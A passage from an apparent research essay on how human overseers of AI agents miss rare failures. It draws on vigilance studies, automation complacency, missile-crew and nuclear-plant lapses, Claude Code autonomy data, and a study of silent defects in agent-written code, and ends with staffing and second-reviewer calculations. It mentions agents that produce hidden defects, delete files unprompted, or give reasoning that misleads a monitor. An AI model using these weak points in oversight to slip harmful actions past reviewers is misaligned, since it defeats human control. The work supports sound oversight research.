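Fleck and Mitroff suggested in 2007 that many misses of rare targets were slips of the hand. When participants could correct their previous answer, they caught many of their own mistakes, so they had apparently seen the target just after pressing the key for "absent". Wolfe's group replied in 2009 that people often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves.

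Wolfe and Van Wert also tested the opposite condition, with a target in 98% of images, and people became more willing to report one. They concluded that the frequency of targets affects how much evidence people want before reporting one and how long they search before giving up, but not how well they can tell a target from a harmless object (abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, 2010).

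Later research mostly supports this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much stricter criterion for reporting one, by 1.80 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and the team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

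Professional training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and American airport screeners both show it. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe estimates that the effect could account for about half of the cancers missed in breast screening. He doubts that radiologists can overcome it by reminding themselves how important the search is.

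Few laboratory studies go below one target in a hundred, which is still common by the standards of AI oversight. The best evidence on rarer targets comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game where players search bags for forbidden items. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2013) analysed millions of these searches. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items were particular kinds of object mixed in with more common ones, so an overseer would be in a similar position if they were used to catching one kind of failure and then met a kind they had hardly ever seen.

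Laboratory figures may exaggerate the prevalence effect for AI overseers, because people who read transcripts seldom learn right away whether they were correct to dismiss one. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people who get this feedback mostly learn that there was nothing to find. In a test with road hazards, Song and Wolfe found the prevalence effect only when they gave people feedback.

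*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, rather than because they become stricter about what counts as a target. In the experiment, 60 people each searched for a T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

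This fits the evidence that lapses cause much of the decline during a watch. But the question came after the search, so people who had just found a T may have been more inclined to say they had been concentrating. Mind wandering also made people slower to answer "absent", whereas low prevalence made them faster, so mind wandering cannot explain why people give up early when targets are rare.

People are slow to change their expectations of how often a target will appear. CREST's *Detecting rare targets* reports that long experience of this frequency influences people more than recent cases or a prediction of what is coming. That may be why Mackworth's danger-zone warning had no effect. Expecting too many targets can also persist. Madhavan and colleagues found that students who had trained on bags that all contained a weapon later raised false alarms on 42% of harmless bags when they had to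 look for unfamiliar weapons. An overseer eight months into an uneventful tour has had far longer than those students to form an expectation, in this case that nothing will go wrong.

### When it makes sense to report less

A stricter criterion can be a reasonable response to a low base rate. Suppose a transcript contains an odd command of a kind that turns up ten times as often in serious events as in harmless work. If half of all transcripts were serious events, the odds would be ten to one that this was one of them. If only one in 10,000 were, the odds would be about 1,000 to one against, and the same command would be a much weaker reason to raise the alarm.

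Whether to report it anyway depends on how the harm from missing a serious event compares with the time wasted on a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes of a colleague's time and the odds are 1,000 to one against a serious event, a report is worthwhile only if missing such an event would be worse than losing about 10,000 minutes, or four working weeks. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers could easily do more harm than that, so the company should want the report.

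Overseers who raise a false alarm have to face the colleague whose time they wasted, while other people bear most of the consequences of a missed event, unless the employer pays overseers for what they catch. It may therefore be rational for overseers to require more evidence before raising an alarm than is best for everyone else.

People may also miss rare failures because they are trying to make few mistakes overall. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, a screener who searched 1,000 bags would miss 35 of 500 targets if half the bags contained one, and 3 of 10 if only 1% did. The screener with fewer targets would miss a far larger share of them, but would make fewer errors and finish sooner. A manager who counted only correct decisions would think that screener was the better one.

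### What false alarms teach an overseer

Take an AI system in which one action in 10,000 is a serious event, and an overseer who reports 90% of serious events and only 1% of harmless actions. Out of a million actions, 100 are serious, and the overseer reports 90 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and the overseer reports 9,999 of those. The share of reports that are real is:

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

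Even though the overseer is very good at the job, only about one report in 112 is real, because there are nearly 10,000 harmless actions for every serious one.

The overseer can improve that share by demanding more evidence. The table shows the results per million actions, assuming the overseer remains equally good at telling serious events from harmless actions and the bell curves are the same as in the earlier worked example.

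| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Serious events reported | Serious events missed | False reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 46 | 54 | 100 | 31% |

In the bottom row, nearly a third of the overseer's reports describe real events. Colleagues would probably take that overseer more seriously than the one in the top row, even though the bottom-row overseer misses more than half of the serious events.

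At 50 actions a day, the overseer in the top row would make a false report about every other day and meet a serious event about once in 200 working days. About two in five such overseers would make 100 reports, most of a year's worth, without one being real. After each false report, someone would investigate and tell them nothing was wrong. When they missed a serious event, they would often hear nothing, because nobody else had noticed it either. This feedback is more one-sided than in the laboratory, where people at least find out about their misses. It would probably teach overseers that they report too much, though none of these experiments tested this pattern of feedback.

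The overseer's reports are right much more often if a filter first removes most of the harmless cases. If one trajectory in 375 in Anthropic's review queue was a serious event, as generously assumed earlier, nearly one in five of the same overseer's reports would be right.

### Automation complacency

People who have seen a system work well may also check it less often, which researchers call automation complacency. It differs from the prevalence effect in that the overseer may never look at the failure. The two tend to occur together because reliable systems rarely fail.

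Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiment in 1993. Volunteers in a flight simulation had to keep a target centred and manage the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to step in when the system failed to correct a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

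After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. People have a reason to stop checking a system that behaves consistently, but when a system has good and bad spells, they keep seeing that it can fail.

The difference disappeared when monitoring the automation was the volunteers' only task, and they detected its failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. This suggests that people with other tasks were shifting their attention to work that seemed to need it more. A user finishing a project while an agent works in the background should therefore be more likely to miss a failure than a reviewer with nothing else to do. But the sessions were short and each included several failures, so they are weak evidence of how a full-time reviewer would do after months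 without one.

Later research confirmed much of this. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it.

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency." Nobody can look at every gauge at once, so a person who checks a reliable gauge exactly as often as its record justifies will still miss some failures. To call that person complacent, researchers would have to show that they checked less often than they should have, not just that they missed failures.

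### Checking a coding agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked for the same problem in people who use AI agents. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking an agent's work at first and then leaving it unsupervised: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another admitted to scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked. Some stopped paying attention deliberately, because the task did not matter much. Others noticed that they had stopped only after something had gone wrong.

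The team then ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in at least basic Python. Each person completed two rounds of three short tasks with a coding agent. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a visible defect for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. The visible defect made an automatic check fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. The code with the silent defect passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. For example, a billing program ignored refunds. The team warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

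People fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Their confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did some checking beyond what the researchers required. Often these checks could not have exposed the defect, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that did expose it, but in five of those they did not recognise what the evidence showed. A manager who counted tests run or messages sent would have thought the overseer was diligent in many of the tasks where the defect was missed.

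Rarity cannot explain why people missed silent defects here, because four of the six tasks contained a defect. The difficulty of spotting each defect clearly mattered, since the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were also short exercises with little at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered.

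A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues describe this as suggestive, because the second group had only six people.

The fall to 9% is also odd, because people fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly 39%. Chance, or differences between the people in such small groups, probably produced some of the drop. It is still plausible that one success is enough to restore trust, but this experiment is too small to show it.

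### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that, in real-world use, people let Claude Code act without asking more often as they gain experience with it. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

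Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. More experienced users interrupted about 9%.

In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop approving each of the agent's steps and instead intervene when something needs attention. The rise in interruptions suggests that they are still actively watching. This change would be sensible if constant prompts had already led people to approve actions without reading them. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

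A more worrying interpretation is that users have stopped paying attention, as the volunteers did in 1993. The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against this than it first appears, because a user who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Some of the increase may therefore come from users interrupting steps they would previously have refused. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treated the increase as small, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

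People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. These figures show that people are present and following the work to some extent, but not whether anyone would notice a harmful action that looked like ordinary progress.

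Other data from Anthropic are mixed. In Claude Code, people interrupted more often on complex tasks, which is consistent with directing their attention where it was needed. But among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a classifier detected some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. Both percentages are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected a human who was not there. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so oversight may decrease on the tasks where it is hardest to do well.

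*Looks Fine to Me* tested whether experience with agents makes people better or worse at catching mistakes, and found no link. People who often delegated work to agents fixed about as many silent defects as those who seldom did. Skill in Python did help, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect of experience, but it gives no support to the idea that frequent use alone improves or weakens people's sense of when to step in.

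The sensible interpretation is more convincing for obvious failures, such as an agent getting stuck or a test failing, because users can let the agent run and still catch them. When a failure is silent, users have to realize that they need to intervene, and in the experiment people were usually confident when they were wrong. Going back to approving every step would not solve this, since a person can approve a silent failure as easily as overlook it. To find out which interpretation is right, researchers would need to measure what share of harmful actions users catch before and after they switch to automatic approval, perhaps by planting test events.

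## How far do findings from polar and space crews apply to people who watch AI?

Polar and space crews live at their workplace for months, while most AI overseers go home after each watch. The table lists this and other differences. Its last column is a generalisation from the kinds of oversight job that exist in 2026, not from a survey of overseers.

| | Polar and space crews | People who watch AI |
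|---|---|---|
| Confinement | They cannot leave for months. | They leave at the end of each watch. |
| Sleep and light | They get little daylight, and their sleep often drifts. | They get ordinary daylight, except on night shifts. |
| Going home | They see the same few people day and night. | They have family, friends and days off. |
| Selection | Agencies screen them medically and psychologically. | Employers mostly hire for technical skill, and many overseers are simply users. |
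| Variety of work | They do maintenance, experiments, exercise and drills. | Specialist reviewers may mainly watch, while users have other work. |
| Length of tour | They usually know the end date. | The post is often open-ended. |
| Danger to oneself | A missed fault could kill them. | A missed failure usually harms someone else, except in a vehicle. |
| Distant managers | They depend on radio or delayed messages. | Managers may sit nearby or work for another company. |

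The difference in daily work probably matters most. Basner and colleagues describe a typical day in Mars-500 in which the men inspected the facility, held meetings, prepared and ran experiments, and exercised between breakfast at eight and supper at about half past seven. Watching for an emergency took up little of the day, whereas a full-time reviewer of AI transcripts may do little else. The varied work may have helped keep the crew's test scores steady, so those scores are weak evidence that such a reviewer would stay alert.

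Hands-on work also keeps people in practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on automated systems for a long time lose the skills they need to oversee them, such as critical analysis and recognising when something looks abnormal. A programmer who spends a year approving an agent's code may get worse at judging code. A study of polar crews would not reveal that kind of decline, because a crew member who services a pump every month should get better at judging pumps.

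Some jobs combine features of both settings, so they offer a rough test of how much confinement matters. If people who go home every day fail in the same ways as isolated crews, months of confinement cannot be the only cause. But we can't tell from these jobs how common such failures are, because most of the cases below drew attention only after something had gone wrong.

### Nuclear missile crews

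US Air Force missile officers work in confinement, but only for about a day at a time. Two officers spend a 24-hour "alert" in a sealed underground capsule, where they monitor ten nuclear missiles and respond to alarms and drills. Only one may sleep at a time. With briefings and the drive to and from the base, each alert takes about 32 hours, and an officer normally does eight a month.

Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force*, questioned 127 people at the three missile bases, including 13 missile officers, for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The officers rated their job stress at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, the highest of nine occupational groups. They averaged 4.4 on a burnout scale, where 4 or more indicates burnout.

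Junior guards and missile-field chefs had the same burnout score, apparently for different reasons. The guards strongly agreed that they were often bored, while the chefs felt overwhelmed rather than bored. The missile officers leaned towards agreeing that they were both bored and overwhelmed. Monotony therefore seems to be only one cause of burnout.

In their written comments, 12 of the 13 officers raised problems with leadership or the organisation's culture, and 11 raised staffing. Eight complained about working conditions, which included old and worn-out equipment, but only two mentioned being away from home. Many people across the bases felt that leaders did not listen, and described micromanagement and a culture of fear and perfectionism. The Mars-500 crew also had more trouble with managers outside than with one another, so this kind of friction can arise without months of isolation.

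According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missileer Burnout*, the Air Force replied that larger surveys, one with more than 7,000 participants, found morale in the missile wings close to the service's average. Thirteen officers are too few to measure the morale of a whole force. But a missile wing also includes mechanics, guards and cooks, so its average could easily hide low morale among the people on watch.

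In 2014, a cheating scandal at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana showed how little commanders knew about their missile officers. The officers took monthly proficiency tests with a pass mark of 90%. At a Defense Department (2014) briefing, officials said officers had felt they needed 100%, and that test scores alone had sometimes decided who was promoted. Four officers were at the centre of a ring that shared answers by text message and photograph, possibly from as early as November 2011. The investigation grew to cover 100 officers who had allegedly cheated or kept quiet about it, and it cleared nine of them.

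The officers apparently knew their job well enough, since officials said none of them had needed the answers to pass. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that when 472 missile officers from across the force retook the test, 95.6% passed, in line with past averages.

More seriously, commanders could learn less from the scores. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led the command, said that fear of failure had kept people from identifying and correcting their weaknesses. The Air Force's investigation report concluded that demands for "zero defect" performance had worsened morale and promoted dishonesty, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*.

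Agents investigating drug use discovered the cheating by chance when they found test material on officers' phones. RAND's researchers had visited the bases while the cheating was probably going on, and had heard about the pressure to be perfect. Wilson was asked whether investigators had directly questioned individuals at the other two bases about cheating. He pointed to focus groups and a general request for disclosures, and said they had found no evidence of cheating there.

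The missile crew case shows that people on watch can hide bad news from their managers for two years, even when they go home between alerts. It doesn't show that a crew missed a real alarm, and the pressure came more from exams than from monotony.

### Peach Bottom

Operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania also went home after their shifts. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), control room staff had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly on the shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. The regulator received a report of this on 24 March 1987. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down its one running reactor within 36 hours.

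On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) adds that staff at times left the control room unattended, played video games and read material unrelated to their work.

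Problems were concentrated on the night shift, which suggests that the body clock played a part. An AI company that wants somebody watching around the clock will create the same difficulty, even in a well-lit office, because some of its staff will have to work during their biological night.

Sleepiness doesn't explain the video games, however, or why nobody stopped any of it. Shift supervisors took part, and the regulator found that managers above them knew or should have known. The memo *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987) records a third-hand claim, passed on by one of the regulator's lawyers, that an operator had twice had to wake a government inspector. Documents filed with the memo include allegations that the plant's management discouraged staff from reporting problems upwards and gave operators no feedback on their performance. Shift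 work was a dead-end career, with too few staff and too much overtime.

There had been warnings. In June 1985, an inspector saw a reactor operator sitting at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had only been pretending to sleep to fool the inspector. A year later, the regulator imposed a $200,000 penalty after a series of errors that it linked to inattention and complacency.

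The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that after the Peach Bottom shutdown, the regulator proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 present or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. With so many people involved, neglecting the watch looks like a shared habit, unlike in Mars-500, where one man made most of the errors and the others did well. A second person in the room at Peach Bottom was little protection because that person had often accepted the same habit.

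### Drone supervision

Drone crews have a similar job with even less to do. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a pilot of the Predator military drone who described spending 12 hours watching a house and "trying to stay awake until someone walks out".

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues at MIT recreated this kind of work in a laboratory in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Volunteers supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. Software planned most of the vehicles' movements and needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The volunteers were distracted almost half the time.

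Some volunteers performed well despite being distracted. The second-best scored only 1% below the best, though he was distracted for almost a third of the session. He looked back at the screen just often enough to help the software when his input was needed. Four of the top five were distracted more than a third of the time. Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching attention efficiently.

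That conclusion needs caution. In the thesis behind the paper, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) found that people who paid more attention generally performed better, especially at tracking targets, and that attention declined over the four hours. Looking away is also safer when the system prompts the operator or a problem can wait. An AI agent may delete the wrong files without prompting the overseer, and the damage may be complete before the overseer looks back.

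Mkrtchyan and colleagues then tested nine MIT students in two four-hour sessions on different days. The students could talk, eat and use their laptops. The task required only about five minutes of work per session, but they spent about 35 minutes on it because they kept giving the vehicles extra instructions. They were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment. According to a questionnaire, most of them did not bore easily, which may explain the difference. Chimes that reminded them to check the screen did not improve their scores overall, although the most distracted student may have benefited.

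The students' extra work bears on the dispute over whether bad design causes the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) contrasts Hancock's view with that of Warm and his colleagues. Warm's group argues that automation makes a decrement more likely, however good the display is, because it turns people from controllers into monitors. The students may have been trying to turn monitoring back into control, which an overseer reading the transcript of a finished run cannot do.

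The second session also gives a small hint of how attention might change over a tour. The students gave the screen their full attention 64% of the time on average across both sessions, but only 58% in the second. Several explained that once they knew the system, they could watch it less and still feel satisfied that things were going well. Two sessions are much shorter than eight months, but people who trust a familiar system would be expected to watch it less.

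### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated, found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact.

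The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, and the driver had looked at the phone for about a third of the trip, so a gradual loss of attention doesn't explain the crash well. Complacency after earlier uneventful drives seems more likely, though one crash isn't enough to prove it. The driver was also in personal danger, sitting in the car, and still didn't watch the road.

The board identified the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. As at Peach Bottom, managers could have discovered the problem sooner.

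### What probably carries over

Lasting differences between people probably carry over to AI oversight. Basner and colleagues found that, on average, 55% of the variation in the Mars-500 crew's ratings came from stable differences between the men rather than week-to-week changes in each man. The figure was 79% for mental fatigue and 67% for stress. Most of these differences appeared early in the mission and lasted until the end. Two of the six men showed no behavioural problems or distress.

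Some of that stability may only reflect how each man used a rating scale, but reaction test results also differed greatly between individuals. The drone volunteers, who were free to leave after four hours, varied widely too. Employers screen overseers less thoroughly than space agencies screen crews, so overseers may differ even more.

People who watch AI will probably also have friction with remote managers, since missile officers complained about leadership far more than about being away from home. The severity will depend on the employer. A reviewer who sits beside the engineers who built the monitor should have less trouble than a contractor who sends reports to another company and never hears back.

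The case for applying the finding that crews report less over time is slightly weaker. Space crews sent fewer messages partly because they had learned to solve problems themselves, whereas people at Malmstrom and Peach Bottom were hiding misconduct, and nobody measured whether their reports became shorter or rarer. But managers in all these settings could mistake silence for good news, and an AI overseer's manager is especially likely to do so because they expect to hear about almost no serious events.

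### What probably does not, and what nobody can judge

Effects of the polar night and thin air should not carry over to overseers in ordinary cities, who have no reason to expect the midwinter dip in mood that crews reported at Concordia or the station's shortage of oxygen. Direct effects of confinement, such as quarrels that grow because people cannot get away from each other, should not carry over either. The same is probably true of the loss of brain volume in Antarctic crews, although researchers have not established which part of the experience caused it. The main exception is sleep that is out of step with the body clock, which night shifts can cause anywhere.

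The gradual slowdown in Mars-500 is much harder to judge, because the men were both confined and short of new things to do, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Full-time overseers could slow down in the same way if monotony was responsible, but an evening at home might prevent it if the cause was confinement. The emotional flatness of psychological hibernation is hard to judge for the same reason, and darkness is a third possible cause.

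A known end date may also have helped the Mars-500 crew, who became more active in their last 20 days. Many people at the missile bases told Hardison and colleagues that they saw no end to missile work, because they did not know when or whether they could leave it. An overseer in an open-ended post might never have the late rise in activity that the crew did.

The crews' steady average test scores are an equally uncertain guide to how overseers will perform. Weekends and ordinary daylight should help overseers do better than the crews, but less varied work and less screening could make them do worse. The mission studies cannot show which effect is larger.

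### The missing study

No published study appears to have followed the same AI overseers for months and measured how many serious events they caught. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code do not measure detection, and the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* covered only six short tasks.

To fill the gap, researchers would need to plant artificial failures in overseers' ordinary work, because real serious events are too rare to give anyone a reliable hit rate. Suppose 100 overseers each check 50 cases a day for 220 working days, and one case in 500 is a planted event. Each person would see 22 planted events in a year, and the group would see 550 in each quarter. If the hit rate fell from 80% in the first quarter to 70% in the last, the drop would be nearly four times its standard error (a measure of how much a result varies by chance), treating each event as independent. That would be a clear result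 for the group, but with only five or six events per person in each quarter, it would be hard to tell which individuals had declined.

The planted events would also make failures less rare, which could raise the hit rate through the prevalence effect. A second group should therefore see only one planted event in 5,000 cases. That group would need about 1,000 overseers to measure the same drop as precisely, so several companies would probably have to take part.

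Overseers should start on staggered dates, so that newcomers and people six months into their tour check the same AI system in the same month. Otherwise an upgrade that made failures harder to spot could look like a decline in the overseers. Sletten and colleagues compared new arrivals with longer-serving staff in Antarctica in a similar way.

Researchers should also randomly assign some overseers to watch full-time and others to divide the day between watching and other work. This would directly test whether varied work protected the mission crews. Weekly reaction tests and sleep records would show whether people who missed planted events were tired or had stopped looking. Counts of reports to managers would show whether overseers report less as a tour goes on.

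The missile officers' experience suggests keeping individual scores away from managers, because overseers who feared for their careers might warn one another about planted events. The researchers would also have to keep track of everyone who quit, because if the most bored overseers left after four months, the average hit rate could hold steady all year even though many of the original overseers had got worse.

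## How many overseers are needed, and how should they be chosen and paid?

A post staffed day and night needs cover for 168 hours a week. If each overseer is on duty for 35 hours, that takes 4.8 people, so the employer must hire five. If each person can watch for only half of their duty time, the post takes ten. The table also allows an assumed 15% of working time for holidays, illness and training, and rounds up to whole people.

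| Arrangement | Hours each person watches per week | People needed | People needed with 15% absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer at a time, watching for all of their duty | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| One overseer at a time, watching for half of their duty | 17.5 | 10 | 12 |
| Two overseers at a time, watching for half of their duty | 17.5 | 20 | 23 |

Overseers could spend their hours away from the screen investigating alarms or improving the monitoring software, which would give them some of the varied work that polar and space crews had.

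A third of the hours in the week fall at night, when the Peach Bottom operators slept. A company with offices in three time zones, eight hours apart, could cover the post entirely in daytime. Each office would cover 56 hours a week, which takes two people if they watch for their whole shift or four if they watch for half of it. Before allowing for absences, the company would need 6 or 12 people in total instead of 5 or 10.

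Many overseer posts can stay empty at night. Someone has to be on duty around the clock only where a person must stop an agent in the middle of an action. If an automatic monitor can pause the agent until a person has looked, the company can leave it paused until morning and lose some of the agent's time. For reviewing finished work, staffing depends more on the number of cases than on the hours covered. If each of Anthropic's 50 weekly trajectories took two hours to read, reading them all would take 100 hours a week and occupy about six people who spend half their duty time reading.

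### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer is worthwhile only if they catch events the first one misses. If each reviewer misses a share m of serious events and their misses are independent, both will miss m² of them. For example, two reviewers who each miss 20% would together miss 4%.

Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, because some failures are harder to spot than others, as with the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. The correlation ρ measures this overlap. Score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score then has a variance of m(1 − m), and the correlation adds ρ times that amount to the chance that both miss:

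P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at 20% and ρ at 0.5, the two reviewers miss 4% + 8% = 12%.

Part of that improvement comes from raising more alarms. If each reviewer also reports 1% of harmless cases, with the same correlation, the pair reports about 1.5% of them. A single reviewer could match that rate by requiring less evidence before reporting. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, that reviewer would then miss 16% of serious events instead of 20%, which is about half of the improvement gained by adding a second reviewer.

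The formula also assumes that people work as hard in a pair as they do alone, but they often work less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) asked 36 people to run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's decisions against the raw data, which they could do up to 144 times. People who worked alone made 112 full checks on average, while those who believed they shared the checking with a partner made 85.

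Together, the two partners checked 125 decisions, not significantly more than one person working alone. If each had picked 85 decisions at random, they would have covered about 119, so the poor result came from each partner doing less rather than from duplicated effort. A study of 36 people could easily miss a real gain of 13 checks, but even that gain would be a small return on a second salary.

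*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) extended this to failures that people had to find. Participants who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than those who worked alone, and again the team did no better than one person. With the same relative drop, a reviewer who catches 80% of serious events when working alone would catch 60% when sharing the work. Two such reviewers would both miss 16% of events if their misses were independent. If the correlation between their misses were 0.5, they would both miss 28%, which is more than the 20% that one reviewer working alone would miss.

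The loss is avoidable. In the same experiments, people in pairs who expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, which gave the pair an advantage. Whether the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict also seems to matter. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, alone or one after the other in pairs. Neither person in a pair reduced their effort when the first person's marks were hidden from the second. If the marks were visible, the second person spent significantly less time searching, but also raised fewer false alarms. Pairs found more targets than individuals under both arrangements.

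Hospitals have long used second checks, and the benefits look modest. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when one person checked and 2.12 when two did. A second nurse who independently caught 80% of the remaining errors would have brought the rate down to about 0.6. Among the breast-screening studies that Cymek reviews, some found that a second radiologist caught slightly more cancers, while others found no difference or too many extra false alarms.

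One reason may be that the second check is often not done properly. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low as reasons. In a hospital simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* notes that most studies comparing single and double checks did not establish whether the second check was independent, so their weak results may be poor evidence of what a careful second check could do.

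An employer who wants two reviewers should have them read separately, record a verdict before they compare notes, and give each of them their own results. It would also help if one began with the model's written reasoning and the other with the commands it ran, since the reasoning alone can mislead a reader, as it misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors. Adding more people is riskier. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey report a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each new person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In this calculation, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

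### Choosing people

The lasting differences between the Mars-500 men appeared early in the mission, so Basner and colleagues suggest that agencies might be able to identify vulnerable people in much less than 520 days. Pre-mission screening had not identified crew member f, who made most of the crew's errors.

Antarctic records suggest that better questionnaires would not have helped much. Palinkas, using data on more than 1,100 Americans who wintered there, concludes that few traits, if any, are useful for predicting how someone will do. He and a colleague studied 119 people who wintered in 1989. Of the things measured beforehand, only depressive symptoms and satisfaction with social support were linked to depressive symptoms late in the winter, and only the earlier symptoms still mattered once both were taken into account. Personality and ways of coping were linked to symptoms measured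 at the same time, during the winter.

These findings are compatible because a person may respond to a monotonous post in a stable way that nobody can detect until that person is in it. Palinkas argues that being at a polar station changes what people can do about stress, so habits that work at home may be useless there. Screening had also removed the candidates who seemed least suitable, which would make any trait look like a weaker predictor than it is among ordinary job applicants.

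Boredom is a possible exception. Among 657 men who wintered between 1963 and 1974, those who reported more boredom at screening later got lower ratings from peers and supervisors for job ability, emotional stability and overall performance. This fits the drone experiment in which students who did not bore easily were seldom distracted. But in the wintering study, some apparently desirable traits went with lower ratings. Men with a strong need for order were rated as less stable and as poorer leaders, perhaps because broken equipment and missing supplies frustrated them more. Hiring the tidiest and most ambitious applicants might be a mistake.

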